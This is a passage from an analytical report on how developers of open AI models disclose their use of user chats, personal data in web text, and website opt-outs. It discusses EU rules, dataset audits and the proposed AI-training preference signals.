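Meta got the point just for naming its sources as Facebook, Instagram and Meta AI, without giving dates, amounts or numbers of users. Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, so outsiders can't estimate the amounts from usage either.

Google refused to name the sources of its training data, arguing in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that detailed reports on the data could help attackers poison it or extract private information. This argument is somewhat convincing for a list of websites, since an attacker could plant text on them, but much weaker for the names of Google's own products. Google already tells users that it may train on their Gemini chats, so attackers know that what they type there could become training data.

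The point awarded for telling users is hard to interpret. The FMTI defines notice as "proactive disclosure", such as a pop-up or a link to a privacy policy. Google shows a link when people create an account, which fits the definition. According to Stanford CRFM, Meta's evidence was that its Privacy Center explains how it uses people's public posts and comments. A person who never visits the Privacy Center could miss this, and the quoted explanation doesn't cover chats with Meta AI, although Meta lists them as a source. Alibaba also has a relevant sentence in a privacy policy but got no credit, because it didn't disclose whether products other than Qwen Chat contributed data.

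Mistral got no credit either, even though its terms are more specific than most. According to Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, the company trains on data from people with free, Pro and Student subscriptions unless they opt out. It also trains on data from people who give feedback in Le Chat, its chatbot, and on data that its moderation system flags. The terms mention the opt-out only for the subscriptions, so a user who has opted out but then rates a bad reply may still be giving Mistral training data.

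### A policy about a service and a report about a model

Mistral explains to users when it may train on their data, but writes on its help pages, "We do not communicate on our training datasets". Someone who used Le Chat on a free account in 2024 can find out that Mistral had permission to train on their chats, but not whether it used them to train Medium 3 or any other model.

Alibaba's documents also leave it unclear whether the company trained Qwen 3 on user chats. According to Stanford CRFM, Qwen Chat's privacy policy says that Alibaba may use "de-identified user content" to improve its services, including its AI models. "De-identified" presumably means that Alibaba removes names and similar details. The quoted part doesn't name a model. The list of subjects in the Qwen 3 report doesn't mention users, but a question about bad backs could fit under several subjects whether it came from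 a book, a website or a chat.

DeepSeek's privacy policy lists prompts, uploaded files and chat history among the data that the company collects. DeepSeek states that V3's pretraining data came only from web pages and e-books. If that is correct, the company did not put its users' chats directly into the pretraining data. But the statement doesn't cover the data that DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3, some of which it also used to train R1. The origin of the fine-tuning data matters more for this question, because real requests are especially useful for fine-tuning.

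The EU summary for DeepSeek-V4 can partly fill this gap. Its full marks for user data suggest that DeepSeek answered "no" to the question about such data. Users of the company's chatbot couldn't have learned this from the privacy policy or the technical report.

Google and Mistral seem to have answered "yes" for Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 3, because the AI Accountability Lab scored how useful their descriptions were, which it normally doesn't do after a "no". Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, has published a summary for its Hy3 model. The lab gave the summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, but these grades cover the whole document, so the section on users could be better or worse. The lab lists no summary for any Qwen model, so people who use Qwen Chat still have only the policy and the report.

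### Meta from Llama 2 to Muse

Meta has changed its position on user data more visibly than the other companies have. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stated in its 2023 report on Llama 2 that the training data did not include data from its own products or services. This clear answer earned Llama 2 its only point on the seven acquisition criteria in the audit by Islam and Zaman.

Llama 3.1 lost that point in 2024. Meta may have changed its practice or only left out the sentence. A reader who relied on the Llama 2 report could easily have assumed that the practice had not changed.

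In 2025, Meta disclosed the opposite practice for Llama 4. According to the model card, the pretraining data for both versions included "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's interactions with Meta AI". Readers can therefore tell that Meta excluded its users' data from Llama 2 and included it in Llama 4, but not what it did for Llama 3.1.

The Llama 4 card still links named products to an open-weight model more clearly than anything else from these companies. Meta earned two of its four FMTI points for data acquisition on the two criteria about users, in a year when its total score fell by 29 points. If the man had written his post on Facebook, he would know that posts like it went into Llama 4. But he couldn't tell from Meta's description whether the company used posts from his country or from the year he wrote his, or whether it removed details such as the name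 of his village.

He has some control over future use of his posts, because Meta states that it trains only on posts and comments whose audience is set to "Public". If he restricts a post's audience, Meta shouldn't use it to train later models. This setting doesn't cover his chats with Meta AI, and King and colleagues found no clear way in Meta's policies to opt out of training on those chats.

Meta has since published EU summaries for three newer models, Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer. The AI Accountability Lab gave each a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These are overall grades too, so they don't show how well Meta described its user data. Llama 4 isn't on the lab's lists of published or missing summaries. Meta released the model in April 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to publish its summary. For now, people who downloaded Llama 4 have to rely on the sentence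 in its model card.

### Why user data is hard to describe

Developers have some good reasons to find user data hard to describe. Whether a company may train on a message can depend on the person's country, age, subscription and settings. Mistral has separate *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union*. Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, according to King and colleagues, while Microsoft excluded users it knew to be under 18. The rules also change, as Anthropic's did in 2025. A sentence like "we train on chats unless users opt out" may therefore be true only of adults with free accounts in one country from a certain month.

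The complexity of these rules makes the data hard to describe in one sentence, but a company's software has to apply them to each message before the company can train on it. The company could therefore publish a table that counts the eligible messages by country, month and type of account. It could also publish the share of users who had opted out.

Deletion is a harder problem. Suppose the man sends his message in March, the developer copies a batch of chats for training in May, and he deletes the message in June. The developer may remove it from his account and its main database, but a model trained on the May copy has already learned from it. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people may have downloaded it by then. The developer could train a new version without the message, but it couldn't replace the copies on other people's machines. A description of the May batch would still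 accurately describe what the model learned from, even though some of the messages no longer existed.

Companies' retention periods for chats make deletion even harder to explain. At the time of the study, Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out and for five years otherwise. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but it disconnected those that human reviewers had read from the user's account and kept them for three years. A user might reasonably think an old chat was gone when a copy was still in the set that reviewers use.

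A developer can record the first and last dates of a batch of user data even though new data keeps arriving, because it has to finalize the batch before training on it. A company may collect millions of messages while it is writing the report on a model, and its policies may change too. Several of the policies that King and colleagues studied changed during their research.

Human reviewers may rate an answer, correct it or write a better one, so a training example can combine a user's words with an employee's. QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, describes "internally annotated datasets" separately from user data, but says its specialists created them partly by labelling user data. A reader who looked only at the description of user data would miss some of the data that came from users.

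Review can also expose people whose names the company has removed. King and colleagues cite a news investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they regularly saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they received. This is a strong reason not to publish the chats, or even a few examples. But without a published sample, outsiders can't check a developer's claim to have removed personal details, as they can with a public web dataset.

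## What is disclosed about personal data in web text?

Developers of open models who document personal data in web text usually list the kinds they tried to remove, but rarely estimate how much there was or how much is left. According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026), many training datasets have no documentation of personal information.

The usual method is pattern matching. A program searches the text for strings with a recognisable shape, such as an @ sign between a username and a domain name. It then either replaces each match with a neutral marker (masking) or deletes the whole document. The table compares two such filters with a newer one that uses language models.

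| | Apertus, web text | First Dolma, web text | Olmo 3, PDFs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Patterns | Patterns | Two language models and a set of rules |
| Target | E-mail addresses, IP addresses, bank account numbers | E-mail addresses, IP addresses, phone numbers | ID numbers, logins, and private details linked to a person |
| Action | Masks each match | Masks up to five matches, deletes documents with more | Deletes the document |
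| Published result | No count given with the description | 0.02% of documents masked, 0.001% deleted | 4.9% of documents deleted |

In *Apertus*, the technical report on the first Apertus models, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) write that they removed personally identifiable information "to ensure privacy". However, they describe masking only e-mail addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network) and IBANs (international bank account numbers), not phone numbers. They left mathematics and code unmasked because pattern matching produces many false positives there. They do not report how many items they masked, though they publish figures for other filters, such as one that removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of several languages. The project released its processing code, so someone with enough computing power could count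 the masked items.

*Dolma*, the paper on Ai2's first corpus, gives more detail. Ai2 chose three types of personal data that patterns can detect "with high precision", because model-based software for recognising names and other details would have been too slow for so much text. It deleted Reddit posts with any match, since most were too short to be worth masking. Ai2 also trained small models on differently treated versions of the data and found no difference in performance, as expected, since the filter changes so few documents.

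For Olmo 3, Ai2 used a very different filter on PDFs collected mainly from academic sites. Ettinger and colleagues explain that the same fact can be harmless in one document and private in another. A conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a person's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. Ai2 therefore used one language model to check the first page of each PDF for sensitive details and a second to identify the document's type from its first 5,000 characters. It then applied rules based on both results to decide which documents to keep, and removed about 8 million of 156 million.

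The gap between 4.9% and 0.02% doesn't measure how much the patterns missed, because the PDFs and Dolma's web pages are different material. The newer filter could at least detect a medical letter with no phone number in it, though it could miss private details that appear only on page 30. Ettinger and colleagues describe no comparable step in their main account of Olmo 3's web text, which makes up 76% of the pretraining mixture. The computation required is a likely reason, because the deduplicated web pool has about 60 times as many documents as the PDF collection.

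Developers also exclude whole sites, but mostly for reasons other than protecting personal data. Ai2 left 26,123 banned or adult communities out of Dolma's Reddit data, and the Apertus team removed sites that disallow AI crawlers. Neither measure would exclude a forum for medical patients that allows crawling.

### What masking leaves behind

Suppose the man on the gardening forum had written this invented comment:

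> This is Mudlark, from Marrow Falls. Since my second back operation in March, I dig sitting on a stool. The cannery has me on light duties until I'm off the morphine. My sister Ruth runs the seed swap, and you can reach her at ruth@example.com or (518) 555-0143.

Dolma's patterns should change only the last sentence:

> My sister Ruth runs the seed swap, so write to *e-mail address removed* or call *phone number removed*.

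The patterns used for Apertus would mask the e-mail address but not the phone number. Both filters would keep the man's nickname, village, employer, operations and medication, as well as his sister's first name, because none of these has a fixed format that a pattern could match. A program could look for names, but deleting every name would also remove those of authors, politicians and characters in novels.

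The combination of details is the bigger problem. Thousands of people have had two back operations, but perhaps only one of them works at the cannery in Marrow Falls, so his colleagues could recognise him and learn about the morphine. A filter that checks each word separately can't detect this, because no single word identifies him. It also can't detect that Ruth never agreed to appear in the comment.

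### What audits found

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. The captions and image addresses came from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. The audit covered a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million samples, although about a fifth of the images were no longer available by April 2025. Hong and colleagues used software to flag possible personal data, then checked the flagged items by hand because many were false alarms.

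They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, as well as 142 samples that linked a full name to a religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A keyword search for CVs and cover letters returned 3,634 images that they could still download, of which 805 were legible and looked real. They matched 168 of these to people with a public online presence, accepting a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title or city. From this they estimate that the whole collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. The true number is probably higher, because a CV counted only if its owner was easy to find online.

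CommonPool's compilers tried to protect people by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and confirmed 854 in which the compilers' tool had missed every human face. This implies at least 100 million images with unblurred faces in the full collection, though most of the faces they checked were small.

The results for faces and scanned passports don't apply to text collections. But the captions are text, and a CV published as an ordinary web page could easily enter a language model's training data.

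The closest equivalent for text is Subramani and colleagues' study of the Pile, an older open collection of 383 billion tokens. They wrote improved patterns for finding three kinds of contact data and ran them on the whole collection. They checked a random sample of 250 matches for each of four patterns and estimated the totals from the share that were genuine.

| Type | Matches | Estimated genuine items | Share genuine |
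|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.3 million | 278,000 | 22% |
| The same, with country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Most of the apparent phone numbers were something else, such as a large number in computer code that happened to start with the Dallas area code. An older set of patterns did even worse, with almost no genuine phone matches. According to Subramani and colleagues, Ai2 used those older patterns for Dolma. The test used different text, but it casts doubt on Ai2's view that patterns can detect phone numbers with high precision. If the patterns were also imprecise on Dolma, its 0.02% may include many documents in which the filter masked a harmless number.

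Subramani and colleagues did not measure how many instances of personal data their patterns missed, and they did not look for names, home addresses or health details. Their estimates therefore cover only the personal data that is easiest to find.

They also tested whether a model could repeat what it had seen, by giving Pythia-6.9b, a model trained on the Pile, the text that came before each of 483 genuine items. The model reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the e-mail addresses. Masking therefore has some value even for addresses that are already public, since a model can otherwise reproduce them for people who never visited the page.

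### What EU law requires developers to tell people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data even if it is publicly available. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person what categories of data it holds, where the data came from, why and on what legal basis it is using the data, and what rights the person has. This duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A developer that trains on a dataset scraped by someone else is normally the controller for its own use of the data, but not for the original scraping.

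There is an exception if informing people individually is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how this exception applies to training data in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026). The EDPB invited comments until October 30 and does not appear to have published a final version since, so the details may change.

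Under the draft, a developer has to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing. It does this for the dataset as a whole, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards. The EDPB gives two contrasting examples:

- A developer collects up to 20 years of forum and social media pages that contain no direct identifiers. It has no means of contacting the thousands or millions of people involved, so it may publish a notice instead.
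- A developer collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and e-mail addresses. It has to inform each of them.

A typical web crawl covers millions of people, like the first example, but includes names and e-mail addresses, like the second. Messaging so many people individually would probably be disproportionate. Still, the EDPB warns developers not to rely on the exception routinely unless they are processing the data for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest.

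Masking e-mail addresses protects people from exposure but also removes the developer's easiest way to contact them. The GDPR doesn't require the developer to keep extra information just to identify people, so if the man from the forum asks for a copy of his data, he may first have to provide his nickname and the text of his comment.

A developer that relies on the exception must always make the information public. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) notes that the exception is not a "blanket carve-out". The draft calls on the developer to state precisely its sources and, for scraped data, the crawler's characteristics. If it cannot list every source, the developer should list as many as it can, describe the types it left out and give its reasons. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of domains and page addresses, with collection dates, where possible.

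The draft guidelines' list of domains and page addresses goes well beyond the EU template's list of the largest domains. With the page addresses, the man could look for his own thread. Under the draft, a developer that used an existing dataset should also help people contact whoever scraped the data. However, the list is good practice rather than a requirement, and the guidelines interpret the GDPR without adding to it.

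The GDPR prohibits the use of health data and several other sensitive categories unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB suggests that a court ruling on search engines may be relevant to developers who collect such data incidentally, provided they take measures to prevent its collection and spread. According to Stephenson Harwood, these measures include deleting any sensitive data the developer identifies and filtering both before and after collection. A filter that detects only e-mail addresses and account numbers would miss the details of the man's operations.

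The EDPB acknowledges that developers may struggle to determine what personal data they have and whom it concerns. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this candour but argues that the draft's requirements don't always take the difficulty into account. For example, developers must list the categories of data, but one that has searched its text for only three patterns can't reliably describe the other personal data it contains.

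### Warnings and inventories

Developers often give a general warning about personal data. CommonPool's compilers wrote that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset". The Apertus use policy, which a participant quotes on the Open Source Initiative's forum, warns that the training data and the model "may contain or generate" information about identifiable people. It also states that people who use the model are responsible for any personal data they process with it.

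Like a "yes" to California's question about personal information, these warnings are accurate but apply equally to a dataset with a few stray e-mail addresses and one with thousands of posts about illnesses. "May" is also too weak when a developer has masked e-mail addresses, because the developer then knows that the original text contained them. The public summary for Apertus 1.5, from Swiss AI (2026), is slightly more specific, but it states only that the data is filtered for personal information "when applicable", which leaves unclear which data the filter covered.

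A general statement may be enough for someone who wants to avoid all models trained on personal data, but Shen and colleagues point out that people looking for their own name need a way to check the data.

Developers can't safely publish an exact inventory of the personal data in web text. A list of every person, with the page and the type of information, would be a directory of people's addresses, illnesses and beliefs. It would be more dangerous than the original pages, which are scattered and often hard to find. CommonPool has a similar problem. Its compilers published the position of each detected face so that software could blur it, but anyone can use the same positions to extract the faces.

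A list of people who asked for deletion would carry a similar risk. The Apertus policy promises a file of hashes that users can apply to block personal data in the model's output. Hashes avoid publishing the data in readable form, but someone could hash a guessed name and check whether it is in the file. According to the model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, no output filter is currently available.

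Publishing totals avoids this dilemma. Subramani and colleagues checked their sample themselves, because giving it to outside annotators could have exposed the people in it, and published estimates for the whole Pile. Developers could do the same after filtering, reporting how many matches of each type they found, what share were genuine and what personal data remained in a hand-checked sample. They would have to avoid figures for very small sites, where even a count could point to one person. Estimates for biographies and health details would be rougher than those for e-mail addresses, because reviewers would have to read whole documents and might disagree about who is identifiable.

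## What is disclosed about opt-outs, and can a site owner check it?

Some developers of open models state that they respect opt-outs, but few say when they checked them. Websites change their rules while old copies of their pages stay in archives. Without the date of the check, a site owner can't tell whether a developer trained on pages that the site had closed to AI after they were archived.

### How a site opts out

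Most sites use robots.txt, which contains groups of rules for named crawlers. The operator of the gardening forum could refuse OpenAI and Common Crawl but still let search engines in:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

GPTBot is the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, CCBot is Common Crawl's, and the slash stands for the whole site. Crawlers that the robots.txt file doesn't name can still visit, so the site owner has to keep adding names as more companies start crawling. The format was also designed to control visits, not how the content is used. Southern reports in *Google's Illyes* (2026) that Google explained in a video that robots.txt covers crawling, not what happens to the content afterwards.

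Terms of service can be more precise and can allow search engines but forbid AI training. However, site owners write these terms in ordinary prose, and most crawlers ignore them.

Owners can also attach a signal to a single page, in its HTML or in the HTTP headers sent with it. Microsoft treats two such tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out but will stop on March 1, 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Text extraction discards these tags, so a developer that kept only the text would need the original HTML to apply them.

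In the EU, an opt-out can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the analysis of large amounts of material by computer. Under Article 4(3), this permission doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice for online content. Rights holders can't opt out of a separate exception for research organisations, so a university group that builds an open model may have more freedom than a company.

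The man who wrote about his bad back probably owns the copyright in his forum comment, so he has the right to opt out, but he can't edit the forum's robots.txt.

### How many sites have opted out

The best-known figures come from *Consent in Crisis* (2024), in which Longpre, Mahari and colleagues studied 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to the open corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to see how each site's robots.txt and terms had changed since 2016.

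| Share of tokens from restricted sites | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, whole corpora | About 1% | 5–7% |
| robots.txt, largest sites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| robots.txt, news sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Restrictions in terms of service were much more common than those in robots.txt, affecting 45–55% of tokens. The two often differed, so a developer that checked only robots.txt would have missed many refusals.

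The figures for robots.txt count a site as restricted if it completely blocked at least one of several AI developers or web archives. Many sites blocked only some of these. Among C4's largest sites, those that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. A developer could therefore remove very different amounts of text depending on which crawlers' blocks it checked for. One that checked only for blocks on its own little-known crawler might remove almost nothing.

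Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, repeated the analysis in January 2025 on FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and found that 8% of its tokens came from sites that by then blocked AI crawlers. This is consistent with the forecast by Longpre and colleagues of a further rise of two to four percentage points by April 2025, although the corpora and lists of crawlers differ.

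In May 2026, the journalism site Nieman Lab found that more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Internet Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *internet archive*, a collection of posts on the subject. Earlier reporting had found that large publishers did this because they feared AI companies would take articles from the archive. These limits may make opt-outs harder to check, because researchers depend on the archive for old copies of robots.txt. Fan and colleagues had to leave the *Guardian* out of their timeline of opt-outs because they couldn't get its old robots.txt files from the archive.

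### What the EU asks providers to report

Field 3.1 of the EU template covers reservations of rights. The provider states whether it has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, and describes how it respected reservations before and during data collection. The description should include the opt-out methods honoured by the provider or, where relevant, by the third parties that supplied its datasets. The provider doesn't have to give the date of any check.

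According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), most of the largest American and European model developers have signed the Code and so committed to following sites' machine-readable preferences. The Code's copyright chapter commits them to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to not bypassing paywalls. These commitments apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it. They do not clearly cover existing archives such as Common Crawl, so a site owner can't tell from a provider's signature how the provider treated opt-outs in archived text.

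### A page from 2021 in a model from 2025

Suppose Common Crawl archives a thread from the gardening forum, and the forum's operator later decides to keep AI developers out.

| Date | What happens | The forum's robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | CCBot archives the thread | Allows all crawlers |
| June 2024 | The operator changes the rules | Blocks CCBot and GPTBot |
| February 2025 | A developer downloads the 2021 snapshot and trains a model on it | Still blocks CCBot and GPTBot |

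CCBot followed the forum's robots.txt as it stood in 2021. The developer never crawled the forum itself, so it didn't violate robots.txt either. It can truthfully say that its web data "respects robots.txt", even though it used the thread eight months after the operator opted out.

The text of Article 4(3) does not settle which date counts. The developer could argue that Common Crawl made its copy before anyone had reserved rights. The operator could reply that the developer made a new copy in 2025, when the reservation was in place. Longpre and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming that a site consented to training just because it had no restrictions earlier.

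Readers don't need an answer to the legal question to find out what happened, but they do need the snapshot, the date of the robots.txt check and the names of the crawlers. A provider could give all of this in two sentences, as in this invented example:

> We used Common Crawl's March 2021 snapshot. In January 2025, we fetched each site's robots.txt again and removed all pages from sites that blocked CCBot or GPTBot.

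The operator could conclude from this that the developer should have removed the thread. Without the snapshot, the operator couldn't tell whether the developer's copy was older than the block. Without the date of the check, the operator couldn't rule out that it took place in 2023, before the rules changed. The operator would also need the crawler names, because a developer that looked only for rules about CCBot would miss a block on GPTBot alone.

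### How Apertus applied opt-outs to old pages

For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues did what the invented provider did, on a much larger scale. They ranked websites by how much text they supplied to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, then selected the top million English domains and the top million in other languages. They fetched the current robots.txt from every selected site still online in January 2025 and looked for rules blocking any of the AI crawlers listed in their appendix. If a site blocked any of its content from these crawlers, the team removed that content from all its crawls from 2013 to 2024.

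This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. The team applied the same method to its mathematics datasets.

The procedure covers at most two million domains, while Dolma alone contains pages from 45 million, so it leaves out most small sites, though each supplies little text. If the gardening forum was outside the top million, the team wouldn't have seen its rules. The team also treated text as usable if it couldn't get the site's robots.txt file. An operator who closed a forum in 2023 therefore had no way to opt out in 2025, and the forum's old pages could stay in the data.

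Site owners can check more of this process than they could for most models, because the team published its code and started from public datasets. They could look for their site in FineWeb, then check whether the site's rules in January 2025 should have excluded it. Confirming the removal would mean rebuilding the full training set, which takes far more computing power than a forum operator is likely to have.

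### What compliance costs

Several members of the Apertus team had already measured how removing opted-out sites from the training data affects a model's performance. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, either with or without the sites that had opted out. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the filtered dataset averaged 42.8%.

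The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from its 5.3-point advantage on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. On the other nine tests, the model trained on the full data scored 0.3 points higher on average. Neither difference is large enough to show that opt-outs affected general performance.

The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on claims that people had altered to mislead language models. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues took models trained on filtered data and continued training them with some of the excluded pages. Adding back the medical pages noticeably improved performance. Medical publishers were among the largest sites to opt out, so a developer of a medical model might lose more than these averages by complying with opt-outs.

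The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This cut the filtered data by another 4%, but the average score was still 42.6%. They suggest that models learned the same facts from other sites, some of which had republished the articles.

Republishing also makes opt-outs less effective. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or tokens with a page from the *New York Times* website, compared with 0.267% in the filtered dataset. Many of the remaining matches were copies on other sites. A newspaper's articles may therefore be in the training data even if the developer honoured its opt-out.

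These results come from small models and the opt-outs in place in early 2025. Respecting opt-outs could reduce performance more for larger models, or if many more sites opt out. Still, the results weaken the argument that developers of general-purpose models need to ignore opt-outs to stay competitive.

### What other developers disclose

The documentation for other open models is less complete. The table shows what their developers disclose about the three details the forum's operator would need.

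| Model | Age of the web pages | Date of the robots.txt check | Crawlers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version | 2013–2024 | January 2025 | Published list |
| Olmo 3 | 104 Common Crawl snapshots | No check described after crawling | CCBot, through Common Crawl |
| Bielik v3, own crawl | November 2022 to May 2025 | Not given | Speakleash |
| Llama 4 | Not given | Not given | Not given for this model |
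| DeepSeek's first language model | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The filters that Ai2 describes for Olmo 3's web text don't include a later check of robots.txt, so the forum's 2021 thread could be in the data despite the 2024 block.

SpeakLeash's description of its crawler suggests that the crawler checked robots.txt at each visit. But the crawl lasted two and a half years, and a site operator who blocked the crawler in 2024 can't tell from the summary whether SpeakLeash kept what it had collected in 2022.

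DeepSeek described the data for its first language model as including "self-collected data respecting robots.txt". That description would be accurate for the thread in the timeline if DeepSeek's own crawler had fetched it in 2021. A site owner who follows Meta's instructions for blocking its crawler can affect future crawling, but doesn't find out what Meta collected earlier.

A site owner can't tell from visitor logs whether a developer got the site's pages from an archive such as Common Crawl. The logs record only the visit by Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, not who downloaded the pages from the archive years later.

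### When somebody else collected the pages

A developer that uses FineWeb-Edu depends on decisions by at least two other organisations. Common Crawl followed each site's rules for CCBot on the day of each visit. Hugging Face then filtered the archived pages to make the dataset. The developer does not learn from either step what a site's terms of service were, whether the site blocked other companies' crawlers, or whether it has changed its rules since.

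A developer that can't say which opt-outs a dataset's compilers honoured may still be able to find out which sites have opted out. If the dataset includes page addresses and crawl dates, the developer can look for old robots.txt files in the Wayback Machine or fetch the current ones, as the Apertus team did. Terms of service are harder to check, though Longpre and colleagues used an automated process to classify the terms of thousands of sites.

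Removal requests are even harder to trace. C4 comes from a Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. If Common Crawl deleted a publisher's pages in 2023 at the publisher's request, the pages would remain in C4 and in every copy of it that developers had already downloaded.

It can also be hard to tell whether Common Crawl itself has deleted something. In a November 2025 investigation for *The Atlantic*, Alex Reisner compared the organisation's assurances with the contents of its archives. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, he found millions of articles from news organisations that normally charge readers. Some paywalls send the whole article to the browser and then hide it with a script, so a crawler that doesn't run the script receives the full text. It is debatable whether text obtained this way counts as lawfully accessible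 under Article 4.

Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* quotes Reisner's strongest accusation, that Common Crawl "appears to be lying to publishers" and is hiding what its archives contain. Common Crawl denied lying and called several claims in Reisner's article "false and misleading". The library record for the article, *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (2025), quotes Common Crawl's executive director as telling publishers that they "shouldn't have put" content online if they didn't want it there.

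In July 2023, the *New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles. A spokesperson for the newspaper said that November that Common Crawl had complied, but Reisner still found many of the articles in the archives. In 2025, the spokesperson said the newspaper understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of them and was still working on the rest, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Common Crawl says it made the changes that publishers requested "to the extent technically possible".

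The newspaper's later statement supports Reisner's finding that the removal was incomplete. It doesn't show that Common Crawl meant to deceive anyone, since deleting one publisher's pages from years of snapshots could take a long time. But if the *Times* couldn't tell for two years whether an archive still held its articles, the owner of a small site, such as a gardening forum, probably couldn't either.

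In June 2026, the publishers' association Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting publishers' content and remove protected material from its datasets, as Southern reports in *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (2026). Tobitt reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) that the publishers had "significant legal concerns".

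### A shared signal for AI training

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is writing one standard that defines AI preferences and another that specifies how sites can attach them to their content. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the deadline for the second moved from August 2025 to August 2026. Both standards were still drafts in November.

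*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI training as using material to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. This includes pretraining and fine-tuning. A site can allow training, disallow it or leave its preference unknown, and the most restrictive preference applies if several conflict. The draft doesn't settle whether, how or when a developer should follow a preference. Even if it becomes a standard, it won't determine whether the forum's 2024 rule applies to the copy from 2021.

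Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on October 30, 2026 that they would support a simpler signal. A site would address one group in robots.txt to `__usage_ai-training` instead of listing every company's crawler. Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, proposed this in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper expects that adoption by the four companies could make it a standard in practice.

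The signal would save owners from keeping track of crawlers' names. Developers could also describe their checks more easily, by naming one signal and the date they looked for it. None of the four companies had announced that it was already following the signal. According to Rijo, Microsoft plans to start on February 1, 2027 and Google early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave no date.

OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* applies the company's commitment only to "foundational generative AI training", which may be narrower than the IETF group's definition. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all release some open-weight models, but Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Common Crawl were not part of the announcement.

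Microsoft will honour the signal "as it crawls", which suggests that it will apply a site's preference to new visits but not to pages it has already collected. If so, an owner who adds the signal in 2027 will still need to know when Microsoft collected the pages used to train a particular model.

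## Are these the hardest categories to describe, and why are they left vague?

Developers of open models describe scraped data and user data poorly, but they describe several other things just as poorly, including some that would be easy to report. A low disclosure rate is therefore weak evidence that something is hard to describe.

### How other categories compare

The October audit by Islam and Zaman allows a rough comparison because it applies the same all-or-nothing scoring to very different facts about 41 releases. The table's last column is not part of the audit.

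| Criterion | Open-weight (of 27) | Fully open (of 14) | What a developer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler name and opt-outs | 0 | 1 | Its crawler's settings, or Common Crawl's instructions |
| Main sources of user data | 2 | 14 | A list of its own products |
| Main sources of licensed data | 1 | 13 | Its own contracts |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 | A language detector |
| Share of each kind of content | 0 | 3 | Page addresses or a classifier |
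| Overlap with test questions | 0 | 0 | A search of the training data for every test |
| Computing power for the final run | 0 | 2 | Its own hardware logs |
| Length of the final run | 1 | 1 | Its own hardware logs |

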